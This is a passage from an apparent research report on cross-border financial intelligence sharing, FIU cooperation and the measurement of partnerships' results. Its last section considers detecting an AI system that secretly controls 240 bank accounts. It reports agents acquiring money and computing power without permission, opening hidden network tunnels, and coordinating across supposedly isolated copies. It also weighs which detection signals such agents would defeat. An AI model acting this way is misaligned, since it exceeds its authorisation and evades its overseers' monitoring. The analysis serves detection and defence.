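The two bodies also report problems that a faster network would not solve. AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group's horizontal analysis finds that many Europe II FIUs show only*, which covers an Egmont review of one of its European regions, lists uneven reports from firms, limited police use of FIU intelligence, and a lack of capacity. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) describes an October 2026 summit of public agencies and firms, where participants found that FIUs receive reports they cannot match across borders.

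### Singapore's formal requests

Formal assistance is slower than an FIU exchange. FATF counted Singapore's requests from 2020 to 2024:

| Status | Received by Singapore | Sent by Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 988 | 234 |
| Executed | 39% | 46% |
| Pending or partly executed | 34% | 42% |
| Closed or withdrawn | 26% | 12% |
| Declined | 1% | 0% |

Nearly half of the pending requests to Singapore arrived in 2024, so some of the backlog is recent. But 108 had been waiting for more than two years while Singapore sought clarifications. Singapore closes a request if the other country does not respond for six months. FATF considered this period short, though Singapore can reopen the request later.

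Part of the delay comes from a legal test. A Singapore court can order a bank to produce records only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that they are likely to be of "substantial value" to the foreign case. FATF objected that an investigator may be unable to show this before seeing the records. Singapore said it interprets "substantial value" as "relevant", but the assessors thought these were very different thresholds.

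Singapore sent about a quarter as many requests as it received, although its main threats come from abroad. Fewer than 1% of its more than 11,000 money-laundering investigations led to a formal request. The police used informal channels much more, sending roughly 11,975 requests to 152 jurisdictions. FATF still thought Singapore should send more formal requests, particularly to recover assets.

Speed matters most in those cases. Other countries executed 65 asset-recovery requests for Singapore and found nothing to recover in 57 of them. Many countries probably do worse, since FATF rated Singapore's international cooperation "substantial", the second-highest of four grades.

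### Matching and joint analysis in Europe

FIUs in the European Union have their own network, FIU.net. IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live* describes a matching function called ma³tch, which lets an FIU check whether its counterparts already know of a subject without sending them the name in readable form.

Suppose Italy's FIU is looking into Paolo Conti, and Spain's FIU has a report about him. The software compares a coded version of his details with coded data that Spain has shared. Italy's FIU learns at once that there is a match and can then ask Spain for the report. If there were no match, Spain wouldn't learn whom Italy was investigating. But the search covers only data that other FIUs have shared, so it will miss a customer whom no bank has reported.

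The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is trying to make exchanges more routine. In a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, it proposed criteria for deciding when a report concerns another EU country. AMLA says FIU.net could apply these criteria automatically and pass on either the full report or a smaller set of key data. Practices now differ between countries, which AMLA says causes delays and legal uncertainty (International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges*).

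AMLA will also coordinate joint analyses, in which several FIUs work on the same case. These could reveal connections that separate requests would miss, because analysts can compare payments and other details without first agreeing on one suspect. Six national FIU delegates had joined the authority by the end of 2025, according to AMLA's *2025 Annual Report Key Achievements* (2026). AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026) set aside 2026 for developing the methods and the criteria for choosing cases. If FIUs disagree about an exchange, AMLA can mediate, but its opinion is not binding.

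Several of these methods are still plans:

| Method | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Egmont requests and rapid response to fraud | Operating |
| Automated matching between Egmont members | In development |
| Pseudonymised matching on FIU.net | Operating |
| EU criteria for passing on reports automatically | Draft |
| Common EU templates and simpler consent rules | Sent to the European Commission for adoption; some requirements due in July 2027, others in July 2028 |
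| Joint analysis coordinated by AMLA | First exercise planned by the end of 2026 |
| EU partnerships between firms under Article 75 | Rules apply from July 2027 |

The dates for the templates come from Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA Finalises FIU Cooperation and EPPO Reporting Standards* (2026), and the date for the first joint analysis comes from AMLP Forum's *AMLA Chair appears before EP's ECON and LIBE committees*.

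Multinational partnerships also exist outside Europe. The Egmont Group says a financial intelligence task force for the Lake Chad and Sahel region has a new information-sharing platform. The group's next strategic plan might require all members to exchange information more systematically (Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* (2026)).

### Banks that share across borders

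An international banking group may hold accounts for the same actor in several countries. If its branches can compare records, they may find a connection before any FIU does.

FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) explains that the main US anti-money-laundering law generally doesn't stop US banks from sharing information with foreign banks, including their own affiliates and banks for which they handle international payments. They can share payment records, the names of account owners, monitoring alerts, IP addresses and device identifiers, but they generally can't reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists.

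Suppose a New York bank finds that five suspicious accounts were opened on one phone. It can send the phone's identifier and the account records to its Paris affiliate, but it must first remove any note saying that staff filed a report or decided not to file one. The affiliate might guess from the records that a report exists, but FinCEN says that this alone does not make sharing them unlawful.

The sharing is voluntary, and the guidance gives no protection from lawsuits. Few foreign firms can use the Section 314(b) safe harbour, so even after the June 2026 fact sheet, the safe harbour would not normally protect a US bank that warns an ordinary foreign bank about a fraudster. US privacy laws and the other country's laws still apply.

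Morrison Foerster contrasts the fact sheet, which covers fraud, with the 2025 guidance, which it read as limiting sharing to money laundering, terrorist financing and other illicit finance. The difference may be smaller than this reading suggests, because the guidance lists fraudsters among the threats that sharing should help combat.

Information moving the other way faces stricter rules. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Paris affiliate needs one legal ground for processing a customer's data and another for sending it outside the European Economic Area. The second can be a European Commission decision that the destination protects personal data adequately. Without such a decision, the bank generally needs safeguards such as approved contract terms or binding rules for the whole group. An exception for important reasons of public interest suits particular cases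 better than a daily feed of customer records.

The New York bank could therefore send Paris a device identifier fairly easily, while Paris might need legal advice before replying with a customer's name. The EU rules that apply from July 2027 should clarify sharing within a group. The European Banking Authority has given technical advice on the subject, and AMLA will develop the detailed rules, according to Projective Group's *EU anti-money laundering package alert* (2025).

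### The 240 accounts in eight countries

Suppose the actor's 40 firms are spread evenly over eight countries. Each country then has five of the firms, with 30 accounts holding $150,000. If no firm finds anything suspicious, the eight FIUs have no suspicious activity reports to exchange.

Some FIUs also receive routine reports of transactions above a fixed amount. Egmont members received 852 million of these in 2024. An FIU with a low enough threshold might have records of the $5,000 transfers, but it would have no reason to pick them out.

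Now suppose one bank in each country reports one mule. Each of the eight FIUs then holds one name, and together the reports cover $40,000. If the first FIU asks the other seven about its mule, they find nothing, because he has no accounts in their countries. A pseudonymised comparison of all eight names also produces no matches.

Payments offer a better lead. If the first mule's $5,000 came from a company in another country, his FIU can ask its counterpart there about the company and perhaps learn of other mules it paid. If the money passed through three foreign countries and each FIU took 60 days to reply, tracing it would take about six months. That would be far too slow to catch stolen money that is still being moved, but the actor in this example leaves the money where it is.

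A joint analysis could connect the eight reports if the same device or paying company appeared in them. The FIUs would first need a reason to choose these reports, which might look like eight minor cases. They would also compare only reports, not all payments as in Project Aurora's cross-border pool.

A banking group could find part of the scheme without waiting for a report. If it owned one of the five firms in each country, it would hold 48 of the accounts and $240,000 of the money. Comparing device identifiers across the group could link those accounts if the actor had opened them all on one phone and the law let the branches compare customers whom nobody yet suspected.

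Even then, a prosecutor who wanted statements from accounts in Singapore would have to explain why the statements were likely to be of substantial value to the investigation. That is hard for one account holding $5,000, because its importance becomes clear only after someone has linked it to the others.

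## Measuring whether sharing finds more crime

At least 84 partnerships worldwide share financial intelligence between authorities and private firms, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *FATF Report*. They usually measure success by arrests, closed accounts, frozen money and suspicious activity reports. In FinTech Global's *Why FATF says data silos are losing the fight on dirty money* (2026), FATF president Giles Thomson makes the stronger claim that partnerships help achieve results "that would not otherwise be possible". Testing that claim would mean working out what banks and police would have found without the partnership. U4 found that most published results come with no explanation of how they were attributed to the sharing.

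### What the usual figures leave out

Suppose a taskforce helps the police find ten accounts and arrest a launderer, and its published total includes all ten accounts and the arrest. If the police would have found eight of the accounts anyway by serving orders on banks, the taskforce added only two accounts and saved some time.

A South African case in FATF's 2026 report shows why it is hard to measure whether sharing finds more crime. A bank noticed signs of a pyramid scheme in some clients' accounts. The country's partnership then brought together three banks and several authorities, and a court froze about $458,000 in 60 accounts. The partnership probably sped up the freeze and may have found more of the accounts. But the bank had noticed the scheme before the group formed and would have had to report it anyway.

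Comparing results before and after a partnership starts doesn't show whether sharing found more crime, because other things change too. FATF gives the example of an Austrian group on shell companies, set up in early 2026. The financial police issued 117 freezing orders in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. FATF says results almost doubled, but it reports confiscation orders of €186 million for 2025 and €18.2 million for the following six months. If the first figure should be €18.6 million, the monthly rate roughly doubled. Even then, one large investigation or a few extra staff could explain the rise.

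The same arrest or seizure can also be counted in several totals. The National Crime Agency credits Operation Henhouse, a February 2026 campaign against fraud, with 557 arrests. Every UK police force took part, and each presumably counts its own arrests as well. Money can be counted twice if one agency reports it when it is frozen and another reports it when a court confiscates it years later.

Partnerships also choose their cases. Suppose the police solve 60% of promising cases and 20% of the rest, with or without help from banks. A taskforce that took all the promising cases and no others would have three times the success rate of ordinary investigations without solving any extra cases.

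Closed accounts are a particularly poor measure. British officials told FATF that, after receiving shared intelligence, some firms had dropped customers whose risk they could have managed. FATF warns that alerts can then move criminal money elsewhere without stopping it. If a launderer loses an account at a member bank and opens another at a non-member, the partnership still counts a closure.

Nobody knows how much crime goes undetected, so a rise in cases may mean better detection or more crime. According to a report cited by U4, suspicious transaction reports based on intelligence from Hong Kong's taskforce quadrupled in 2024, while confiscated proceeds rose 34%. Growing fraud could explain both increases.

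### Where the 1% and 2% figures come from

Some critics compare the money that authorities recover with an estimate of all criminal money. The recovered share is usually below 1% or 2%, as in the Europol estimate that BIS cites for Project Hertha.

Pietschmann and Walker (2011) produced the best-known global figure in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They combined earlier estimates and concluded that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder in 2009 (range $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion). They put the share seized or frozen at "much less than 1% (probably around 0.2%)", which implies about $3.2 billion. Ronald Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), later arrived at 0.1% by comparing about $3 billion recovered with $3 trillion of criminal money. The recovered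 amounts are nearly the same, and Pol's rate is half as high because his total is almost twice as large.

The European figures have a similar weakness. For Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), 21 national asset recovery offices supplied figures on seizures and 15 on confiscations. Europol averaged the seizures after removing the highest and lowest figure for each year, then used GDP to scale the result up to €2.4 billion for the whole EU. The highest figure was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion every year, so one office reported more than Europol's estimate for the whole EU. That office's seizures alone would be 4% to 8% of the assumed €110 billion of criminal income. It may have valued property differently from the others, but removing its figures greatly lowered the estimate.

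Europol itself warned that many estimates of criminal profits are "mythical numbers" based on unclear data and methods. Wahl (2020) reports in *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* that the European Commission nevertheless repeated the resulting figures of 2% and 1% in 2020.

Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) raised the estimate of seizures to €4.1 billion and compared it with criminal income of €92 billion to €188 billion. Those figures put the share seized at 2.2% to 4.4%, but Europol concluded that the true share was below 2%. It reasoned that even €188 billion was surely too low, because a single operation had led to seizures of almost €900 million. Criminal income would have to exceed €205 billion for the share to fall below 2%, and one large operation doesn't show that it does.

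| Source | Recovered per year | Assumed criminal money per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker, world | About $3.2 billion (implied) | $1.6 trillion | Probably 0.2% |
| Pol, quoted by Marginal Revolution, world | $3 billion | $3 trillion | 0.1% |
| Europol, 2016, EU | €2.4 billion seized, €1.2 billion confiscated | €110 billion | 2.2% and 1.1% |
| Europol, 2023, EU | At least €4.1 billion seized | €92–188 billion | 2.2–4.4%, but judged to be below 2% |

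Authorities very probably recover only a small part of criminal income, since every estimate suggests this. But the estimated percentages are far too rough to measure what sharing adds. If a partnership increased EU seizures by €100 million a year, the share recovered would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point at most, while the uncertainty in the 2023 total alone changes that share by more than two points.

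Estimates of total laundering are no better for tracking progress. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, writes that laundering has not been meaningfully curtailed and remains consistent with long-standing estimates of 2% to 5% of global GDP. That range dates from 1998 and is so wide that laundering could have halved since then, from 5% to 2.5% of GDP, and still fall within it.

### What starts an investigation in Singapore

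Singapore publishes better evidence than most countries on where its cases come from. FATF's 2026 evaluation counted 11,189 money-laundering investigations between 2020 and 2024:

| What started the investigation | Original crime in Singapore | Original crime abroad | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' complaints | 8,861 | 302 | 9,163 | 82% |
| Referrals from other agencies and related investigations | 1,496 | 17 | 1,513 | 14% |
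| Foreign authorities | 2 | 247 | 249 | 2% |
| Financial and other intelligence | 77 | 187 | 264 | 2% |

ACIP, Singapore's partnership between authorities and banks, started 18 of these investigations and advanced another 154. FATF considered such co-operation a strength but thought the number of new cases was insignificant compared with the total.

Singapore's FIU received 282,354 suspicious transaction reports over the same five years and passed on 30,918, or 11%, as analysed intelligence reports. Of the intelligence reports it passed on from 2021 to 2024, 17% started an investigation and 14% supported one already under way. Multiplying 11% by 17% suggests that about two in every 100 suspicious transaction reports helped start an investigation. This is a rough estimate because the periods differ slightly and several reports can lead to the same investigation. The FIU's software also sent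 out about 201,000 automated reports, and there are no statistics on how investigators used them.

The 82% share for complaints partly reflects police policy. Singapore's police open a money-laundering investigation for every report of online fraud, and most of these cases concern money mules. Without the complaint cases, intelligence would account for 13% of the remaining investigations, even though it would have found no more cases. So the figures don't show that a victim's complaint is 40 times as useful as financial intelligence.

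Authorities seem to struggle to investigate crimes that nobody complains about. In 2022–2024, 42% of the analysed reports on fraud started an investigation, compared with 8.5% of those on tax crime and 2.5% of those on corruption. Banks may not be noticing corruption themselves, since news stories or ACIP meetings prompted 94% of the reports of suspected corruption in 2021 and 2022.

Singapore's largest laundering case shows that intelligence can still uncover illicit wealth without a victim coming forward. In 2021 the authorities noticed a surge in luxury property purchases, and the FIU reviewed earlier reports about very rich individuals. Some described large sums entering Singapore with no apparent link to crime, and others questioned documents about the source of the money. After an 18-month covert investigation, police arrested ten people in August 2023 in a case involving about S$3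 billion and linked to illegal online gambling abroad. But the authorities had bank reports and conspicuous home purchases to work from, and the actor with 240 quiet accounts might not generate either.

### Studies of partnerships

Most studies of partnerships ask participants for their views. U4 describes a 2017 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, that interviewed the heads of FIUs, who estimated that 80% to 90% of suspicious reports had no immediate value to active investigations. Among financial-crime leaders at private firms, 85% to 95% disagreed that the reporting system led to effective discovery and disruption of crime. These answers help explain why countries wanted partnerships, but they don't show that partnerships do better. A report with no immediate value may become useful years later, as in Singapore's gambling case.

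A 2020 survey by RUSI's Future of Financial Intelligence Sharing programme counted 22 information-sharing partnerships established since 2015 and found that most operated on a small scale. The programme later surveyed platforms that share information about fraud (Maxwell, 2026, *FFIS Research*). Of these, 91% considered cross-border sharing very important or essential, but the most common answer was that they had no significant co-operation with foreign platforms. The survey is good evidence that platforms share less across borders than they want to, but it can't show how much fraud more sharing would prevent. Its sponsor, Nasdaq Verafin, sells fraud-detection software.

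A Europol-backed partnership surveyed seven national partnerships in 2025, according to U4. Respondents rated how often different kinds of sharing helped criminal investigations, and largely agreed that sharing regularly did, for example by making formal demands for records more precise. The organisers acknowledged that the answers were subjective and not necessarily comparable. KPMG's 2023 evaluation of the Dutch Fintell Alliance found that putting bank and FIU analysts in one office made communication more direct and improved collaboration. This finding does not show how much more crime the alliance detects.

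FATF's 2026 report, based partly on a survey answered by 78 delegations, also says there is limited data on whether partnerships improve reports of suspicious activity. The US Government Accountability Office found a similar gap when it audited the government's identity-matching service for banks.

### Comparing the three kinds of sharing

Lead-driven sharing has produced the most real cases. In 2023 Hong Kong's taskforce identified 6,400 new suspicious accounts, more than half as many as the UK's JMLIT found in its first ten years, and contributed to freezing or confiscating about $51 million. Such numbers make it fairly clear that banks can identify accounts investigators didn't know about. We don't know how many of those accounts investigators would have found through ordinary legal orders.

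With suspicion-driven sharing, one can often trace a bank's discovery back to another bank's warning. That makes the UK underground banking case in the first section convincing, but warnings that are mistaken or go unanswered rarely become case studies. Singapore's COSMIC platform publishes how many extra suspicious reports its banks filed in a year, but doesn't compare those banks with similar ones outside the platform.

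Discovery-driven sharing has the best-controlled tests but the least evidence from real crime. Aurora and Hertha measured how much data from across institutions improved detection, but only for simulated launderers. The Alipay test found real schemes but didn't compare the results with what institutions would have found using only their own data.

In another real case, analysts, police and bank staff in Australia's Fintel Alliance examined tens of millions of data points and identified about A$4 million in suspected "cuckoo smurfing", where a launderer pays criminal cash into the account of someone expecting a legitimate transfer from abroad. The sum is modest for so much data, although the work also produced new suspects and leads. This limited evidence matters because the 240 accounts call for this kind of sharing.

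### Critics and defenders

The harshest critics judge the whole AML system by how little money it recovers. *Uncomfortable truths?* concludes from this that the system "appears almost completely ineffective". Pol adds that compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion a year, about a hundred times what authorities recover. These arguments depend on the weak totals described above, and they ignore any crime that the system deters. An article on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, argues more soundly that arrests and seizures measure what the police do and don't show whether there is less crime.

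Other critics think partnerships address the wrong problem. Vogel, a legal scholar cited by U4, argues that detection often fails because public authorities lack the resources to assess the reports they already receive. Singapore's caseload partly supports this argument. Its FIU has 23 analysts for an average of 56,000 suspicious reports a year, or about ten per analyst every working day. Software does much of the sorting, but FATF considers this FIU well resourced, and most countries probably have less capacity. Fisher, another scholar, prefers a stricter legal duty to file good reports. Under voluntary sharing, a bank chooses what to disclose and may hide its own failings. One law firm listed a lower risk of enforcement action among the reasons for banks to join partnerships.

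Defenders of sharing cite cases that no single bank was likely to solve. The Dutch Fintell Alliance uncovered an underground banking network with more than 200 accounts, 600 companies and an estimated €200 million in suspicious transactions. U4 reports that FATF thought institutions were unlikely to have identified it alone. Partnerships also give banks feedback, which should improve their reports. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value* (2025) summarises US findings that reports of suspicious activity often support investigations by adding details or corroborating evidence.

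Defenders of sharing have shown that it sometimes finds networks that banks working separately would probably miss, but not how often this happens or whether spending the same money on more FIU analysts would find more.

### A trial with 20 banks

A trial could answer much of this if it were planned before the banks began sharing. A new scheme for pooling transactions could admit banks in stages, and those still waiting to join would serve as a comparison group, which the evaluation of the UK's fraud repayment rules lacked.

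Suppose 20 banks want to join the pool. The organisers pair banks of similar size and randomly choose one from each pair to start now, while the other waits a year. In the year before the trial, each group of ten found 1,000 accounts that investigators later confirmed as illicit. During the trial, the banks that joined find 1,500 and the banks that waited find 1,200. Since the waiting banks find 200 more without the pool, the better estimate of the pool's effect is 300 extra accounts, rather than the 500 given by a before-and-after comparison of the banks that joined.

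Displacement could distort this result. If launderers moved to the waiting banks, those banks might find more illicit accounts because they had more, and the trial would understate the benefit to the banks that joined. To check, organisers could count how many customers who lost accounts at member banks opened new ones elsewhere within six months. They might be able to get this figure from a national register of bank accounts, at least for people who kept using the same name.

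Withholding some alerts would show more directly how many extra illicit accounts banks find because of the pool. Suppose the pool produces 2,000 alerts, and the operator withholds 400 at random for 90 days. Banks investigate the other 1,600 and confirm 480 illicit accounts, or 30%. Over the same 90 days, their own monitoring leads them to 60 illicit accounts among the 400 withheld, or 15%. At that rate, they would have found 240 of the 480 without the pool, so the alerts added 240. With only 400 alerts withheld, the true number could be anywhere from about 180 to 300 because of chance. The alerts also led banks to investigate 1,120 customers whom they did not confirm as illicit, nearly five for each extra illicit account.

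Holding back an alert could let a thief escape with a victim's savings, and the law may require a firm to act on what it knows. The operator would need the supervisor's agreement and should send urgent alerts immediately. If the pool produced more alerts than staff could review, the operator could choose randomly which of the less serious ones would wait, since some would have to wait anyway.

The trial should also separate the benefit of pooled data from the benefit of better software, which accounted for at least half of Aurora's headline gain. For example, if the alerts lead to 100 confirmed networks, reviewers who don't know the outcomes could run the pool's software on each bank's records separately. If they recognised 70 of the networks that way, only the other 30 would have required records from more than one bank.

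None of these steps measures the crime that everyone missed. To do so, the organisers could plant their own schemes, with permission from supervisors and a few senior people at each bank. Volunteers would open accounts in their own names and move lawful money as instructed, much as recruited mules do. Suppose there are 20 schemes with 12 accounts each, or 240 in total. In ten schemes, money passes between the accounts, while in the other ten, each account receives money from a different source and then stays inactive.

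If the pool detected eight of the ten active schemes and one of the ten quiet ones, its overall recall would be 45%, but that average would not show how poorly it detected slow accumulation. Ten schemes of each type is also a small sample. A pool that detects only half of active schemes on average would still catch at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time.

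## Could pooled visibility reveal distributed AI agents?

Suppose an AI system controls the 240 accounts in the running example, alone or through hundreds of copies working together. It earned the $1.2 million lawfully by selling programming work, and its developer doesn't know about the money. There is no victim to complain to a bank or the police.

Detecting this requires showing that software makes the decisions for these accounts, that one system or a group of cooperating copies makes them all, and that nobody with authority over the system approved. Showing that software operates an account isn't nearly enough. If a commercial AI agent worked on 20% of the million accounts at the 40 firms, a perfect test for AI use would flag those 200,000 accounts along with the 240, for a precision of about 0.1%.

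Finding the same AI model behind two accounts doesn't show that they're under common control either. Two customers of one agent company may use identical software, but each agent follows its own customer's instructions. The 240 accounts are under common control because the copies follow one plan and could combine the money. An analyst would have to infer that plan from payments and logins.

A bank's customer has to be a person or an organisation, so accounts used by AI agents would still be in the names of mules, companies or invented people. A bank might catch an invented customer, but it would have much less evidence for identifying a willing mule with a genuine identity.

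### What agents can do with money in late 2026

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its AI agents, called dots, pay by card. It is initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real one. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents buy things without asking, within limits on spending, category or time.

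An agent can't easily build up its own money with this wallet, because every purchase draws on an identified person's card. Agents have more freedom with access to a bank account, which some services provide by using customers' login details. US firms began blocking such access in October 2026. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab was shutting out agents that tried to log in for clients. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at large banks.

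Banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts, some of which had attempted transactions that broke bank policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. Axios reported that some agents seemed to have gone beyond their customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

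An agent with a crypto wallet can pay for things without a card or bank account. The most widely used system for such payments is x402, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes how it works. The agent asks an online service for something, such as a search result. The service replies with a price and a payment address, the agent's wallet sends stablecoins, and the service delivers what the agent requested. Nobody has to open an account with the service or approve the payment.

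It is hard to tell how much of this activity comes from AI. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, points out that a ledger doesn't record whether an AI controls a wallet, so its count covers any software that pays without a person's approval. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that the number of payments doesn't measure adoption, because an interested party can easily manufacture them.

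Estimates of x402's size also differ. FintecDaily reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis, and the others come from TRM Labs' *Who’s actually paying*, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* and Splunk's *The Agent Economy*.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | Since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Chainalysis | To September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | About 30 cents |
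| Visa (adjusted) | Since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Splunk | 30 days in 2026 | 75 million | $24 million | 32 cents |

Splunk's figure for a single month is larger than Visa's adjusted total since the launch. Differences in how analysts treat artificial payments may explain much of that gap. The sums are small by any of these counts. An agent that spent the whole $1.2 million through x402 would account for about 2% of TRM's total and 8% of Visa's, so it might well stand out for now.

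Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with more than 60 partners including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 is meant to prove that a person authorised an agent's purchase, which x402 doesn't do by itself.

### Agents that acted without permission

The clearest public case of an agent seeking money without permission is ROME, which a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training to program. During training, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency, which involves using computing power to run a blockchain in return for coins. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, ROME did this without explicit instructions. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that ROME diverted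 the team's processors and opened hidden network connections.

The company discovered ROME's cryptocurrency mining when its firewall flagged strange activity from the training servers, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*. No bank or exchange detected it, and financial monitoring would have had nothing to examine until someone moved or sold the mined coins.

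There appears to be no public case of an AI agent secretly spreading money over many accounts, though such a case would be hard to notice. There is better evidence that large numbers of agents can work together without permission. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages during a test, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on another company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted more than 70,000 messages and files over several days in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

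Those agents were trying to pass a test, not to earn money. But they divided up work among themselves for days, which suggests that nobody was watching closely enough to stop them quickly. Running 240 bank accounts would require less coordination than that, although opening them would mean getting past identity checks. The investigators could read the agents' messages and more than a thousand records of their reasoning and actions, while a bank would have nothing comparable.

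### Transfers between the accounts

If the accounts pay each other, pooled transaction data could connect them. Suppose the AI system sends money around a ring of all 240 accounts, with one transfer from each account to the next. A payment-system operator could have a record of every transfer, and so could a pool of all 40 firms. If the accounts were in random order, a pool of five firms, like the Dutch TMNL, would have records of about 56 transfers. Only about four of those would connect two accounts inside the pool, so analysts would see a small part of the ring, broken into many short fragments.

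The operator or pool could find the ring by searching the transaction graph for cycles, whereas JMLIT and Section 314(b) would need someone to become suspicious first. If the accounts never pay each other or a common party, the graph has no links between them for a search to follow.

Small businesses that trade with each other also pass money around in chains and rings. Commercial agents could make such patterns more common, since one customer's agent may buy data from another's and sell the result. Analysts would then find long chains of lawful payments, none of which a person had approved.

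### A common source of funds

Suppose one software company paid the AI system for its programming work by sending $5,000 to each account. The company's bank would record all 240 payments, but they would look like an ordinary payroll.

Pooled data also shows what happens to the money after it arrives. Employees spend most of their wages on rent, food and other bills, while the money in these accounts stays where it is. If analysts noticed that all 240 recipients had kept every dollar for months, they would have good reason to ask the company whom it had paid. But someone would have to run that particular search, and employees who received a bonus in a separate savings account could look much the same.

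If the AI system instead sold its work through a freelance platform with 500,000 sellers, the common payer would be an almost useless clue. The platform could detect the system more easily than the banks could, because it has the sellers' messages, login records and finished work. It might notice that 240 supposedly unrelated sellers wrote nearly identical code, but honest freelancers who use the same AI model also produce similar code.

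On a public blockchain, an analytics firm could search for a private wallet that funded many exchange accounts, but the search would also find employers that pay staff in stablecoins.

### A common payee, such as a compute provider

An AI system needs computing power to run, so a seller of computing power is a likely common payee. FintecDaily reports that inference, which means running an AI model to produce an answer, is the largest category of x402 purchases. An answer might cost 2 cents and a piece of code 8 cents.

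The provider has the best view because it receives every customer's payment. A card network or payment processor might also have records of payments from many banks. If the provider receives x402 payments at one address, anyone can list the wallets that paid it.

The provider could learn very little from a customer list alone. If it had a million customers, the 240 accounts would make up 0.024% of them. It could narrow the search by checking whether different customers' programs exchange data or use the same stored files, which no bank can do. The search might begin when its security staff notice odd activity, as happened when Alibaba's firewall flagged activity by ROME, or when the police ask about one customer. But shared files can have an innocent explanation, because students on an online course may also open separate accounts and run identical programs on the same files in the same week.

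The firm with the strongest evidence would also struggle to share it in the US, because cloud providers usually cannot join Section 314(b).

### Shared devices and identity details

If the AI system opened all 240 accounts from one machine or reused a few phone numbers, an identity consortium would probably be the quickest way to find them, without anyone having to suspect them first.

Commercial agents weaken this evidence considerably. Suppose 100,000 people let one company's agents manage their accounts at the 40 firms, and all the agents connect through the company's servers. A rule that flags any device seen at ten or more firms would flag those servers and everyone who uses them. If the 240 accounts used the same service, they would be about 0.24% of the accounts flagged.

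The agent company could help because it knows which customer each agent works for. If one customer's agent was managing 240 accounts in other people's names, the company could see that. A proof of authorisation like AP2's might let a bank check this without asking the company for its customer list. But it would not expose a mule who had willingly given permission, because the proof would be genuine.

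Firms disagree about how to treat agents in the meantime. Blocking all of them, as Schwab is trying to do, should make the remaining software-driven logins more suspicious, but it also takes a useful service away from honest customers and teaches the firm less about how authorised agents behave. OpenAI wants the opposite, and is working with fraud-detection companies such as Sardine and Signifyd so that their systems recognise legitimate purchases by agents, according to Constantin. The more of these purchases the systems accept, the less useful signs of automation become as a warning.

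### Payments made at the same time

Pooled data might also reveal copies of one system when they act at the same time. Suppose each of the million accounts at the 40 firms makes one payment a day at a random time, an average of about 694 payments a minute. If the copies' 240 accounts all pay in the same minute, the total rises to about 934, far more than chance would normally produce. The increase doesn't show which payments belong together, since about 694 of them are ordinary.

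If the 240 accounts do this again on another day, the analyst can look for accounts that paid in both minutes. An ordinary account has about a one in two million chance of having done so, so the list would contain the 240 accounts and probably at most one innocent account. Coordinated timing could therefore be strong evidence of a link, even between accounts that share no payer, payee or device. A payment-system operator is well placed to look for it because it has the exact time of every payment.

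Real payments are not random, however, because wages arrive and bills fall due on the same days each month. A commercial agent that pays 20,000 customers' electricity bills at 9:00 on the first of every month would create a much larger group with perfectly matched timing. In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn that agents behaving alike could also put payment systems under strain.

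No suspicious customer would prompt this search, so it would have to be routine analysis of everyone's payments. It also depends on the copies acting at the same moment, which cooperating systems don't generally need to do.

### What official bodies and AI researchers have said

FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, published in 2025, includes a scenario similar to the 240 accounts. In it, AI agents recruit and manage money mules, move funds through hundreds of the mules' accounts, and launder millions of dollars a month using gambling and gaming sites. FATF took several of its scenarios from real cases but doesn't identify which. It suggests responding with tools such as network analysis and information sharing through consortia.

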